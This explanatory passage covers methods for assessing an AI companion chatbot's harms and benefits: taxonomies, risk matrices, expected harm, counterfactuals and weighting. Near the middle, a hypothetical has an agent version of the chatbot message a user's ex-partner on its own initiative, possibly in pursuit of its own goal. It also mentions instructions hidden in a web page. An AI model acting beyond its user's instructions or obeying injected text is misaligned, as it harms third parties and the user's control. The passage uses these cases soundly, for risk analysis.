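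Records of past incidents can confuse these roles. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, lists the hackers in one incident at Meta as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they exploited. When Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), they identified each system's provider and deployer themselves instead of relying on such labels. A team that uses cases from the database should do the same, because a guardrail meant for deployers, such as contract terms, won't deter a hacker.

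### Output, use and institutions

A harm can arise in what a system produces, in how people use it, or in the wider institutions and markets around it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) calls these three layers capability, human interaction and systemic impact, and uses misinformation as an example. Testing a model's output shows how likely the model is to make factual errors. Whether people are misled depends on who they are, where they use the system and whether the application labels its content. Damage to public trust in shared media also depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions.

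A tester can find out in an afternoon whether the chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye. The company would have to observe users to learn whether the pleading keeps them up late. It would need years and a great many users to learn whether friends confide in each other less. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that some systemic effects emerge only at scale, so a trial with 200 people could not reveal them. The company can respond to the first two effects by rewriting the goodbyes and adding a bedtime setting, but it has little power over the habits of a whole society.

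Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between the layers as gradual, and a study by Allmendinger and colleagues supports this. They had two language models independently code a sample of incidents and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.73 to 0.80 for the layer. Both models came from the same developer, so they may share biases that raise their agreement, although the main model also agreed closely with a human coder (0.92 across all labels). Members of a product team will sometimes put the same effect in different layers, and when they do, it is worth asking why.

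Coarser schemes can cause a team to miss an effect entirely. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Dependence on a chatbot involves neither malice nor malfunction, so it would have to go under systemic risks, which include risks to human autonomy, even though it begins with an individual user. A team looking for faults and attackers could easily overlook it.

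### Time, reversibility and people

An immediate harm leaves no time to react, so the guardrail has to be in place beforehand. If a harm builds up over months, the company can notice it and step in, but only if someone is measuring it. Slattery and colleagues record timing differently, by whether a risk occurs before or after deployment. Of the risks they coded, they classified 62% as occurring after deployment and only 13% as occurring before it. A team that thinks only about launch day could overlook earlier harm to the contractors who read hundreds of suicidal messages to label training data for the crisis detector.

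Effects differ in whether they can be reversed. The company can refund a mistaken charge, so a good complaints desk may be enough protection. It can't undo a death or make a husband forget what he has read, so only prevention helps in those cases. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) treats reversibility and duration as attributes that change how ethically serious a harm is, separate from what kind of harm it is.

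Harm to people who don't use the system needs separate attention because they see no warnings and can't switch it off. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast two incidents from November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and independent news outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed how its search engine works. The student could close the chatbot, but the outlets had no similar way to avoid the change. An in-app reminder to take a break may help a chatbot's user, but it won't reach the ex-partner whose private details the chatbot has stored.

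An effect may also be concentrated on a few people or spread over many. If 100,000 users each lose six minutes of sleep, the total is 10,000 hours, but probably nobody will complain. If twenty users stop sleeping properly, the total is far smaller, but each of them is harmed far more. The company could address the small, widespread loss by changing a default for everyone, such as switching off notifications after 11 p.m. It needs a way to find the twenty users who are badly affected and someone to contact them.

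Here are six of the chatbot's effects sorted on all these axes. In this version, the company sells the app for use at home and excludes emergencies in its terms and advertising.

| Effect | Purpose or misuse | Where it arises | When | Reversible? | On whom | Concentrated or spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users feel less lonely | Intended purpose | Use | The same evening | Yes, it may fade | Users | Spread out |
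| Users go on to seek professional care | Intended purpose | Use | Weeks later | Partly | Users | Concentrated on a minority |
| Frequent use turns into dependence | Intended purpose | Use | Months later | With effort | Users and their families | Concentrated on heavy users |
| Someone in crisis gets a bad reply | Misuse by the user | Output | At once | Not if the user dies | The user and their family | Concentrated on a few |
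| A husband reads his wife's conversations | Misuse by an outsider | Use | Any time after she writes | No | The wife and the people she wrote about | Concentrated on a few |
| Employers drop staff counselling | Misuse by a deployer | Institutions | A year or more later | Slowly | Employees and counsellors | Spread out for employees, concentrated on counsellors |

The table shows why dependence and the bad crisis reply need different protection, though both are serious harms to users that a simple list might group under "mental health". A bad crisis reply can do irreversible harm within seconds, so the check has to run before the user sees it. Dependence develops slowly enough for the company to watch for rising use and offer help. Several cells are guesses, though. For example, "with effort" is based on the assumption that dependent users can recover, which the team should mark as an open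 question.

### Taxonomies of harm and benefit

A taxonomy gives the team standard headings for its effects, and an empty heading may show where nobody has looked. Most taxonomies cover only harms. The one that Tantalaki and colleagues used in ECHO, by Shelby and colleagues, has five types:

- **Allocative harms:** people lose opportunities, resources or support.
- **Quality-of-service harms:** the system works worse for some groups.
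- **Interpersonal harms:** it damages relationships, autonomy or well-being.
- **Representational harms:** it stereotypes, demeans or erases groups.
- **Social system harms:** it worsens inequality or damages the environment, for example.

Dependence on the chatbot would go under interpersonal harms, which include loss of agency or control. Relief from loneliness has no heading.

The repository by Slattery and colleagues is larger but also covers only risks. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains, one of which, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers emotional dependence and weakened social ties. The frameworks it draws on addressed eight of the 24 subdomains on average, so a team that uses just one framework as a checklist will probably leave large gaps. The repository doesn't include how likely or severe each risk is, so it can help a team complete a list of risks but not rank them.

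Taxonomies leave out benefits partly because of their sources. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) draws on earlier taxonomies and a large repository of documented incidents. People report incidents when something goes wrong, so these reports don't record ordinary benefits to users. Researchers also have no agreed taxonomy of AI benefits to build on, according to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025). Standards bodies sometimes treat benefits separately, as in ISO/IEC's *Beneficial AI systems*, which covers ways of measuring AI's value and different stakeholders' views of it.

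If the team sorts effects with a taxonomy that covers only harms, it will describe the harms specifically but the benefits only in vague, promotional terms. It may also overlook what users lose to guardrails. Suppose the company considers a filter that ends any conversation in which a user mentions feeling sad. A list of harms would show the several risks that the filter removes, but not that it also removes most of the comfort that people subscribe for.

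In *SAFETYANALYST*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of both harmful and beneficial effects. SafetyAnalyst is a system for judging whether a language model can safely answer a given prompt. For each prompt, it lists the people affected, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of those actions, then uses a formula to combine everything into a score. Li and colleagues found that earlier taxonomies classified actions, such as defamation, rather than their effects on people, so they wrote their own list, drawing on two moral philosophers. Bernard Gert's account of common morality starts from harms that any rational person wants to avoid, such as death, pain and loss of freedom. John Rawls's "primary goods" are things that people need whatever their plans in life, such as liberties, income and the social basis of self-respect.

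The result has seven categories of harm, divided into 15 narrower ones, and each has a matching benefit. The chatbot's entries might look like this:

| Category | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A user in crisis dies after a bad reply | A user in crisis gets help in time |
| Psychological | A heavy user becomes anxious without the app | A user feels calmer at night |
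| Social | A user loses touch with friends | A user rehearses an apology and makes up with a brother |
| Property | A user keeps paying for an app they no longer want | A user sleeps better and keeps a job |
| Liberty | A user believes false advice about medication | A user learns what a panic attack is |
| Collective | Employers close counselling services | Waiting lists for counselling become shorter |
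| Ecological | Data centres use more electricity | None that is easy to defend |

False advice comes under liberty because Li and colleagues count access to accurate information as part of a person's freedom. Leaving the ecological cell empty is also useful, since filling it just for symmetry would make the product look better than it is. SafetyAnalyst itself sometimes lists far-fetched benefits. For a prompt asking why businesses should not hire homeless people, it listed the benefit that government agencies could use the harmful answer as evidence for better regulation of AI.

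Pairing can also lead to double counting. "Prevention of death" is one of the benefits, so a team that adds a crisis detector might record fewer deaths twice, as a smaller harm and as a benefit. The team can avoid this by comparing harms and benefits with the same baseline and entering each change once.

The taxonomy's severity scale is harder to apply to a product because it combines several of the axes in the previous table. A "minor" harm is isolated, reversible and temporary, whereas a "major" one is systemic, irreversible and persistent. One user's death is isolated but irreversible, and a one-day outage for all subscribers is widespread but temporary. Most people would call the death major, but neither case fully fits either definition, so the team should keep reversibility and spread in separate columns. SafetyAnalyst also analyzes one prompt at a time, so it would probably miss an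 effect that builds up over thousands of harmless conversations with the AI, such as friends gradually ceasing to confide in each other.

SCSP's *Appendix 1 Harm Benefit Category Tables*, which the American think tank wrote to help regulators identify important uses of AI, also pairs harms with benefits. Its psychological tables list "Addiction/Attention hijacking" as a harm and "Companionship" as a benefit. One form of the companionship benefit is human-like interaction "where human-to-human interaction is not otherwise available". Many users don't meet this baseline condition, as the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues showed, so a company that claimed the benefit for every subscriber would be overstating it. The tables also include a harm to people who may never use the system, the devaluation of their occupation, which would cover the counsellors whose employers replace them.

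ISO/IEC 42005 has a short annex called "Harms and benefits taxonomy", which is marked "informative", meaning that it gives guidance but sets no requirements. *AI system impact assessment* (2025), a description by the British standards body BSI, lists responsibility, transparency, fairness, consistency, reliability, safety, security and privacy among the taxonomy's factors. Most of these are qualities of a system, whereas SafetyAnalyst's categories describe what happens to people. A chatbot could be transparent, reliable and secure and still leave a user with fewer friends. A team that starts from the standard's factors still has to work out what each would mean for a particular person, such as the retired bus driver.

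### Two hard cases

Suppose users start phoning their relatives less at night. A sister with small children gets more sleep, but a widowed father loses the call he looked forward to all day. A single entry for "fewer calls" would leave out the father if marked as a benefit, the sister if marked as a harm, and both if marked as neutral. SafetyAnalyst handles this well because it lists effects for each affected person, so the sister and the father get separate rows. One person may also need two rows, since the sister sleeps better but hears less about her brother's illness.

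Keeping the effects in separate rows also helps when the team considers guardrails. A message such as "Is there someone you could ring tonight?" would help the father but wake the sister again. The team might limit the suggestion to early evening, but it probably wouldn't think of this if it had already offset one effect against the other.

The other case involves an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. Suppose a later version of the chatbot can send messages for its users. One man tells it every night how much he misses his ex-partner, and one night it messages her in his name. He didn't ask it to, and the company never instructed it to do anything like this.

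The man was using the chatbot for emotional support at home, as the company advertised, so the effect arises within the intended purpose and the company can't blame it on misuse. The effect is immediate, and nobody can unsend the message once she has read it. It also falls on someone who may never have used the app.

The chatbot's message is unintended in the sense that neither the makers nor the user aimed for it. Its classification is less clear under the repository by Slattery and colleagues, which counts a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The message was an expected step if the goal is the chatbot's own, perhaps to reunite the couple, but an accident if the goal is the company's. The definition is also hard to apply when the system isn't an agent. For example, a company that knows its crisis detector misses one message in fifty expects those misses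 but doesn't want them. The team should therefore record separately who aimed for an effect and who foresaw it.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to either a human or an AI is a simplification, since many risks come from the two interacting. They put 21% of the coded risks in an "other" category, which covers interactions and unclear causes. They also include a subdomain for AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. Because that subdomain appears in a public database, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent acting without instructions.

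The ex-partner could receive the same message for other reasons. The man might have told the chatbot to write to her after she had asked him to stop, which would be misuse by a user. A stranger might have hidden an instruction in a web page that the chatbot read, which would be misuse by an outsider. If the app showed the man every message and waited for his approval, he could stop the ones he never asked for, whether they originated with the chatbot or the stranger. But this wouldn't protect the ex-partner if he wanted to send the message, so she would need her own way to block messages from the app.

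## Estimating how likely and how large each effect is

The chatbot's makers now have a sorted list of effects. To learn which effects matter most, they need to estimate how likely each one is and how much difference it would make. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but it doesn't explain how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method in the Act's impact assessment or in the European Commission's later guidelines.

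### Probability times magnitude

The simplest combination is expected harm. The team multiplies the probability of each harm by its magnitude and adds up the results:

expected harm = (probability₁ × magnitude₁) + (probability₂ × magnitude₂) + …

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of losing 20 hours of sleep over a year to late conversations, and a 50% chance of losing 4 hours to notifications. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 hours. This is an average over many users, some of whom would lose no sleep, while one in ten would lose at least 20 hours.

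A probability also needs a clearly defined event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can look rare per interaction and common per year. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's conversations contains a bad reply to someone in crisis. If 20,000 users each have 200 conversations a year, the company should expect about four such replies among the four million conversations. The chance of at least one is about 98%. Both "one in a million" and "98%" are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would quote the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this selective measurement "risk hacking" and recommend giving estimates under several interpretations.

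Expected harm can understate rare disasters, because multiplying even an extreme harm by a tiny probability can give a small number. It also requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to weigh lost sleep against a death. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors judge severity before estimating probabilities for the harms that are severe enough. They argue that the AI Act already implies this order, because it prohibits some practices regardless of how often they cause harm. For the chatbot, the team would carefully estimate the probability of a bad reply in a crisis, even if they believed it was rare.

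### How a grid can get the order wrong

Teams without good numbers often use a risk matrix. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, then multiply the two ratings. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives example definitions of these ratings for AI. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 means a mild inconvenience, and a severity of 5 means a death or a loss of more than $10 million.

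With these anchors, a mild inconvenience that almost every user experiences scores 5 × 1 = 5. A one-in-200 chance of death also scores 1 × 5 = 5, although it would mean 500 deaths among 100,000 users. So does a one-in-ten-million chance of death, which would probably cause no deaths in a group that size. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this loss of detail "range compression". He showed mathematically that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

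A grid can also put the smaller risk first. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares a car and a plane that both leak oil:

| | Size of each leak | Impact rating | Frequency | Frequency rating | Score | Oil leaked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 litres | 2 | Weekly | 3 | 6 | 26 litres |
| Plane | 100 litres | 4 | Every six months | 1 | 4 | 200 litres |

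The car gets the higher score, but the plane leaks almost eight times as much. (Krisper miscalculates the car's total as about 100 litres.) One cause is that the top impact rating covers everything above ten litres, so a leak of 100 litres gets the same rating as one of eleven.

Finer scales would reduce this error, but the multiplication would still be unsound. The ratings are ordinal, which means they show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one of the chatbot's risks has likelihood 3 and severity 4, and another has likelihood 2 and severity 5. The first scores 12 and the second 10. The team could just as well number the severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of the schemes Krisper lists. The first risk would then score 3 × 8 = 24 and the second 2 × 16 = 32, so the second would rank higher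 only because the team had numbered the levels differently.

Cox's most serious warning is about hazards that become less frequent as they become more severe. He showed that a grid can lead to decisions worse than random ones for these hazards. The harms from a companion chatbot probably follow this pattern, with many small annoyances and a few catastrophes. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the warning on twelve infection hazards in Canadian blood transfusions, whose frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand. The grid still correctly ranked the "medium" risks above the "low" ones, and the researchers found reversals only after adding data points generated from a fitted curve. They concluded that a grid should inform decisions but not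 drive them.

If the chatbot's makers use a grid for their first discussion, they should at least define its likelihood levels with consistent numbers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), each level covers odds ten times higher than the level below, so a one-in-200 chance of death would sit several levels above a one-in-ten-million chance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports an argument for such coarse bands, which is that precise probabilities are unsuitable for new or rare events with little historical data.

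### AI Harmonics

A team that can say which harms are worse, but not by how much, could try to work with the order alone. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this. It uses the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents involving AI and automation. In March and April 2024, experts made 816 annotations recording the type of harm and the group affected. Vei and colleagues then ranked nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9).

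Each type of harm has a score, called AIH, based on the share of cases that fell on each group. The score is the area under the curve of the cumulative share plotted against the severity rank. Political and economic harms scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Autonomy harms (0.53) and financial and business harms (0.51) scored lowest.

With nine groups, the area (AIH) equals the average severity rank minus 0.5, divided by 9. Political and economic harms therefore fell on groups with an average rank of about 8, and financial harms on groups with an average rank of about 5. Vei and colleagues say AIH measures how concentrated severe harm is, but an average can't measure that. If half the cases fall on the lowest group and half on the highest, the score is 0.5, the same as if every case fell on the middle group. Averaging also treats every step between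 ranks as equal, although the method is meant to avoid assumptions about distance.

A more basic problem is that the ranking orders the people affected, not what happened to them, so an artist's death would count as less severe than a nuisance to the general public. Vei and colleagues present the ranking as an illustration that users can replace, and they tested how much the results depend on it. Up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups barely changed the order of the harm types (rank correlations of 0.97 or more). But when they allowed any ranking of the groups, the score for political and economic harms could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. Political and economic harms came first largely because most of them fell on the public and the government, the two groups at the top of the original ranking.

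AIH also leaves out how often each type of harm occurs, so it can't replace an estimate of likelihood. The chatbot's makers could still borrow its idea of ranking harms without invented numbers, by asking users, relatives and clinicians to rank them and checking whether the same harms rank highest in each group. If the groups disagreed, that would show that "severity" depends on whom the makers ask.

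### What would have happened otherwise

An effect's size is the difference between what happens with the system and what would have happened without it, so measuring how users change after they sign up isn't enough. People are likely to subscribe to a chatbot during a bad week, and many would feel better later even without it. Suppose new users' average loneliness score falls from 50 to 44 in a month. If the average for similar people without the chatbot falls from 50 to 45, the chatbot accounts for one point of the six-point improvement.

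The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind that the university's researchers ran with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students reported less negative mood after chatting than after journaling.

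The answer therefore depends on which outcome is measured and what the chatbot is compared with. Compared with a journal, Sam improved mood but made no detectable difference to loneliness. It did worse on loneliness than a stranger did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the 21-day trial mentioned earlier also found no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games. That trial used Replika, a commercial chatbot (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). These results are evidence against the main benefit the makers claim, but they aren't conclusive. The UBC researchers note that students have many chances to meet people, and that more isolated groups, such as elderly adults, might gain more.

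Estimating a harm also requires a baseline of what would have happened without the AI system. A useless reply to a user in crisis does more damage if they would otherwise have phoned their sister than if they would have told nobody. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this comparison for attackers who use AI by first estimating the risk from attackers with little or no AI, then estimating how much AI increases it.

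### Better on average, worse for some

A system can beat its baseline overall and still leave particular people worse off. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show how this affects decisions to use AI, with the example of clinicians who read medical images for signs of cancer. All their numbers are illustrative. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer:

| | With AI, the clinician finds the cancer | With AI, the clinician misses it |
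|---|---|---|
| **Alone, the clinician would have found it** | 135 | 10 |
| **Alone, the clinician would have missed it** | 25 | 30 |

With the AI, clinicians find 160 cancers instead of 145. They find 25 that they would have missed without it, but they also miss 10 that they would have found without it. Lehner and Yeo call these 10 "counterfactual misses". Among the 800 healthy patients, false alarms fall from 180 to 160, because the AI prevents 90 and causes 70.

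Lehner and Yeo then calculate expected utility by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. They assign 2 points to finding a cancer, −10 to missing one, 1 to a correct all-clear and −1 to a false alarm. Expected utility is 0.18 points per patient for clinicians working alone and more than twice that, 0.40, for clinicians with AI.

The hospital deciding whether to keep using the AI also has to consider how people react to the AI's errors. A cancer that a clinician missed because of the AI can lead to a malpractice suit, so it subtracts a further 30 points if a review uncovers the AI's part in it. A cancer found thanks to the AI adds a further 5 points if anyone notices. Lehner and Yeo set the chance of discovery at 80% for the first and 1% for the second, because missed diagnoses often lead to reviews and nobody investigates a correct one. The ten misses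 alone lower the expected utility by 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.24 points per patient, and all the counterfactual cases together lower it by 0.248. The expected utility of using the AI is therefore 0.400 − 0.248 = 0.152, which is lower than the 0.18 for not using it.

This result is fragile, because using the AI would come out slightly ahead, at 0.182, if reviews uncovered 70% of the AI's misses instead of 80%. Lehner and Yeo also treat the outcome values as the benefit to patients but justify them by the facility's fees and insurance costs. A patient would surely rate a missed cancer as more than ten times as bad as a correct all-clear is good. The example therefore shows that patients and hospitals can have different interests in the same system, but not how often they do.

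Lehner and Yeo also ran six simulations of different ways to use the AI. They varied how often the AI and the clinician disagree while keeping each one's accuracy constant. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 91% of cases. More disagreement therefore leaves more room for improvement, but also more cases where the AI overrides a correct clinician. In the table, zero is the result for clinicians working alone.

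| How the clinician uses the AI | Outcomes | Overall result for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every reading | Better by about 0.04 | Negative, and worse with more disagreement |
| Accepts all confident readings (about 65% of cases) and reads the rest alone | Better by up to 0.078 | Most negative where outcomes are best |
| Accepts only confident findings of cancer and reads the rest alone | Better by up to 0.066 | Positive |
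| As in the previous row, but considers the AI's advice and explanation in the other cases | Better still | Can become negative |
| The same, with half the penalty for misses caused by the AI | Better | Positive |
| Reads every image first and asks the AI only when unsure, with half the penalty | Better | Positive |

The third way of using the AI has a slightly smaller average benefit but avoids nearly all the serious misses, because the AI can never lead a clinician to dismiss a cancer. Explanations improve outcomes, but they can also lead a clinician to accept a wrong answer. These results come from a model with 42 adjustable settings, not from observing clinicians, but they are still a good reason to estimate effects separately for each way of using a system. For example, a user who phones a friend first and opens the chatbot when nobody answers has a different baseline from one who never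 phones.

### Estimating benefits

Teams can easily overstate a benefit by leaving out the work needed to get it. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) provides a planning form for projects that use AI agents, which users and developers ideally complete together. They enter a baseline value and an expected value for each of five types of benefit: time, quality, risk reduction, new capabilities and cost. This turns a claim like "faster" into a measurable difference.

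The form counts time savings after subtracting the time people spend overseeing the system. Suppose the university that offers the chatbot to students also lets it draft a summary for the counsellor before a student's first appointment, if the student consents. Each draft saves 20 minutes of writing, but the counsellor spends 12 minutes checking it against the conversation. With 150 students a month, the gross saving is 50 hours and the net saving is 20. If careful checking takes 25 minutes, the university loses 12.5 hours a month.

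The form wouldn't show that last result well, because Lobentanzer defines benefits as always positive and records what might go wrong as separate risks. A team that uses it should let the net figure fall below zero. The form does make optimism easier to spot, because users and developers each state their confidence in an estimate and write down the assumptions behind it. If the counselling service is highly confident of saving time and the developers aren't, they should discuss the difference before anyone cancels a counsellor's contract. Lobentanzer has begun applying the form to real projects but hasn't yet reported whether its estimates prove accurate.

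Benefits that people feel are harder to estimate than benefits measured in minutes, but the same questions apply. For "users feel less lonely", the makers should record what they compared the system with, how long the improvement lasted and what users gave up for it. The UBC results suggest that the estimated range for this benefit should include zero, at least for students.

### Evidence, and ranges instead of single figures

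A pilot gives the most direct evidence about a team's own product, particularly if it has a comparison group, but it gives little evidence about rare harms. If none of 200 pilot users comes to serious harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of serious harm is still about 1.5%, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of people observed. At that rate, 1,500 of 100,000 users would be seriously harmed. Gasiola and colleagues warn that entering a probability of zero for anything not yet observed rewards companies for collecting less data.

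Incident records can show that a harm is possible and how it came about, but they rarely include how many people used the system without harm, so they can't supply a rate. They also miss effects that nobody can discover. Lehner and Yeo give the example of a new algorithm that replaces an old one in parole decisions. If the new algorithm releases someone the old one would have kept in prison, and that person commits a serious crime, journalists can find the case. Nobody can find the crimes that the new algorithm prevented by keeping someone in prison. A chatbot's records would have a similar gap, because they would include a harmful conversation but not a friendship that faded.

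Experts can help where data are scarce. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming business as usual and once assuming practical mitigations. For dangerous AI capabilities under business as usual, they gave catastrophic harm within five years an average probability of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows the uncertainty in the panel's average, so individual experts may differ far more. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

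The chatbot's makers could ask a few psychiatrists to do the same for a missed crisis message. A psychiatrist might estimate a 70% chance of no lasting harm, a 28% chance of harm at the middle levels and a 2% chance of death. A single rating of "moderate" would hide the 2%. But experts are less reliable at judging their own performance. Lehner and Yeo expect clinicians to overestimate how well they would have done without an AI, and therefore prefer measured error rates.

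Affected people know things about severity that experts may not, such as how it feels when an update changes a companion they rely on. They are less able to judge what would have happened without the chatbot, because they have experienced only what happened with it. The makers should also ask former users, since a survey of current subscribers leaves out everyone who quit because the app made them feel worse.

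Whatever the evidence, the team should record a low and a high estimate with the reasons for each. A record for missed crisis messages could look like this:

| Quantity | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages per year | 1,000 | 5,000 | Pilot results, scaled up to the expected number of users |
| Share that the detector misses | 1% | 4% | 10 misses in a test with 500 messages |
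| Missed messages per year | 10 | 200 | The first two rows multiplied |

Reporting only "about 60" would hide the possibility of 200. But the full range is probably too wide, because the two quantities are unlikely to be at their extremes at the same time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* addresses this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range, combines the values and records how the results are distributed. The team could do this in a spreadsheet.

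The simulation can't correct for a poor test. The range of 1% to 4% reflects only the random variation in a sample of 500 messages. If the test left out slang, the true miss rate could be well above 4%, so the team should widen the range or repeat the test with slang included.

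## Weighing benefits against harms

The makers of the companion chatbot now have estimates of how many people will feel less lonely, become dependent or get a bad reply in a crisis. To decide whether the benefits justify the harms, they also need to judge how much each effect matters. The simplest method is to give each effect a number of points per person, multiply by the number of people affected and add up the results.

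The invented figures below cover 100,000 users over one year. One point stands for a year in which someone feels noticeably less lonely.

| Effect | People | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users feel less lonely | 20,000 | +1 | +20,000 |
| Users seek professional care | 1,000 | +5 | +5,000 |
| Users become dependent | 5,000 | −2 | −10,000 |
| The chatbot handles a crisis badly | 20 | −500 | −10,000 |
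| Net result | | | +5,000 |

The benefits come to 25,000 points and the harms to 20,000, so the chatbot has a net benefit of 5,000. But many people think a company should worry more about hurting someone than about failing to help someone else. If the team counts every point of harm double, the net result is −15,000. It is negative whenever harms count for more than 1.25 times as much as benefits, and the team can't determine by measurement whether 1 or 1.5 is the right weight.

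The result also depends heavily on the number of badly handled crises, which the team knows least about. Suppose its estimate ranges from 5 to 100:

| Crises handled badly | Net result, equal weights | Net result, harms doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +12,500 | 0 |
| 20 | +5,000 | −15,000 |
| 100 | −35,000 | −95,000 |

At equal weights, the break-even point is 30 crises. A pilot with 200 users would be too small to show whether the chatbot falls above or below that number. The UBC trial also casts doubt on the largest benefit. If this chatbot had no effect on loneliness either, the first row would drop to zero and the net result would be −15,000 even at equal weights.

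### Who gains and who loses

Half the harm in the table falls on 20 people, while most of the benefit is a small improvement for 20,000. The total would be the same if the harm were spread thinly over everyone. The total also doesn't show whether the same people appear in several rows. If all 5,000 dependent users are among those who feel less lonely, each of them gains one point and loses two, so they would have been better off without the chatbot. The table also leaves out people who don't use the app, such as the widowed father who no longer gets a call.

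The points also imply trade-offs that the team may not have noticed, and that few teams would state explicitly. Suppose 2% of badly handled crises end in death, 28% cause a lesser lasting harm worth 100 points, and the rest cause no lasting harm. A team that uses an average of 500 points is then counting each death as 23,600 points, as much as a year of relief from loneliness for 23,600 people.

Reporting the ratio of benefits to harms, here 1.25, can be misleading because a ratio can favor a system that does very little at very low cost. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models, compares two systems whose correct answers are worth a dollar each. One answers 20% of requests correctly at a cost of one cent per request, and the other answers 90% correctly at ten cents. The first has the higher ratio of value to cost, 20 compared with 9, but the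 second produces more net value per request, 80 cents compared with 19.

### SafetyAnalyst

SafetyAnalyst, the system whose paired taxonomy of harms and benefits appeared earlier, computes a sum like this for each prompt, on the assumption that a chatbot answers it helpfully. Its language model arranges the effects by stakeholder and action, and labels each one by likelihood (low means under 30%, high means over 70%), by extent, from minor to major, and by whether it is immediate. This produces a branching "harm-benefit tree", which a separate formula turns into a score:

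harmfulness = the sum, over all stakeholders, actions and effects, of (γ × action weight × likelihood weight × extent weight × immediacy weight)

Here γ stands for discounts on delayed effects and on benefits. The formula subtracts benefits, and a score above zero means the prompt is unsafe to answer. The formula has 28 adjustable weights: 16 for kinds of harmful action (such as deception), five for the likelihood and extent of harms, five for the likelihood and extent of benefits, and two for the discounts.

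Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how phishing scams work. The heaviest harm, to people whom scammers might target, adds 0.21 to the prompt's score. Three benefits, such as users learning to recognise a scam, subtract 0.13 each. With all the other effects included, the score is −0.05, so the prompt is narrowly safe. A company that wanted to be stricter about deception could give it more weight, which might make the same prompt unsafe.

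Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 prompts from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that labels prompts as harmful or benign. They then tested the system on public benchmarks using F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. SafetyAnalyst averaged 0.812, while rival moderation systems scored below 0.72. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers only asked for a verdict, scored 0.816. SafetyAnalyst's main advantage is therefore that people can inspect its reasons and change its weights. But it is slow, taking about 6 seconds per prompt against 0.22 for the best rival.

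The fitted formula gives a benefit 7.59% of the weight of a comparable harm, so about 13 benefits would offset one harm. Very few useful products would pass a test that used this discount. If the chatbot's makers applied it, their 25,000 points of benefit would shrink to about 1,900, and the net result would be roughly −18,100.

The labels behind the 7.59% recorded whether a prompt was harmful. Someone can call a prompt harmful without considering its benefits, so the figure is not a finding about human values. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels may have under-represented the benefits of a helpful answer.

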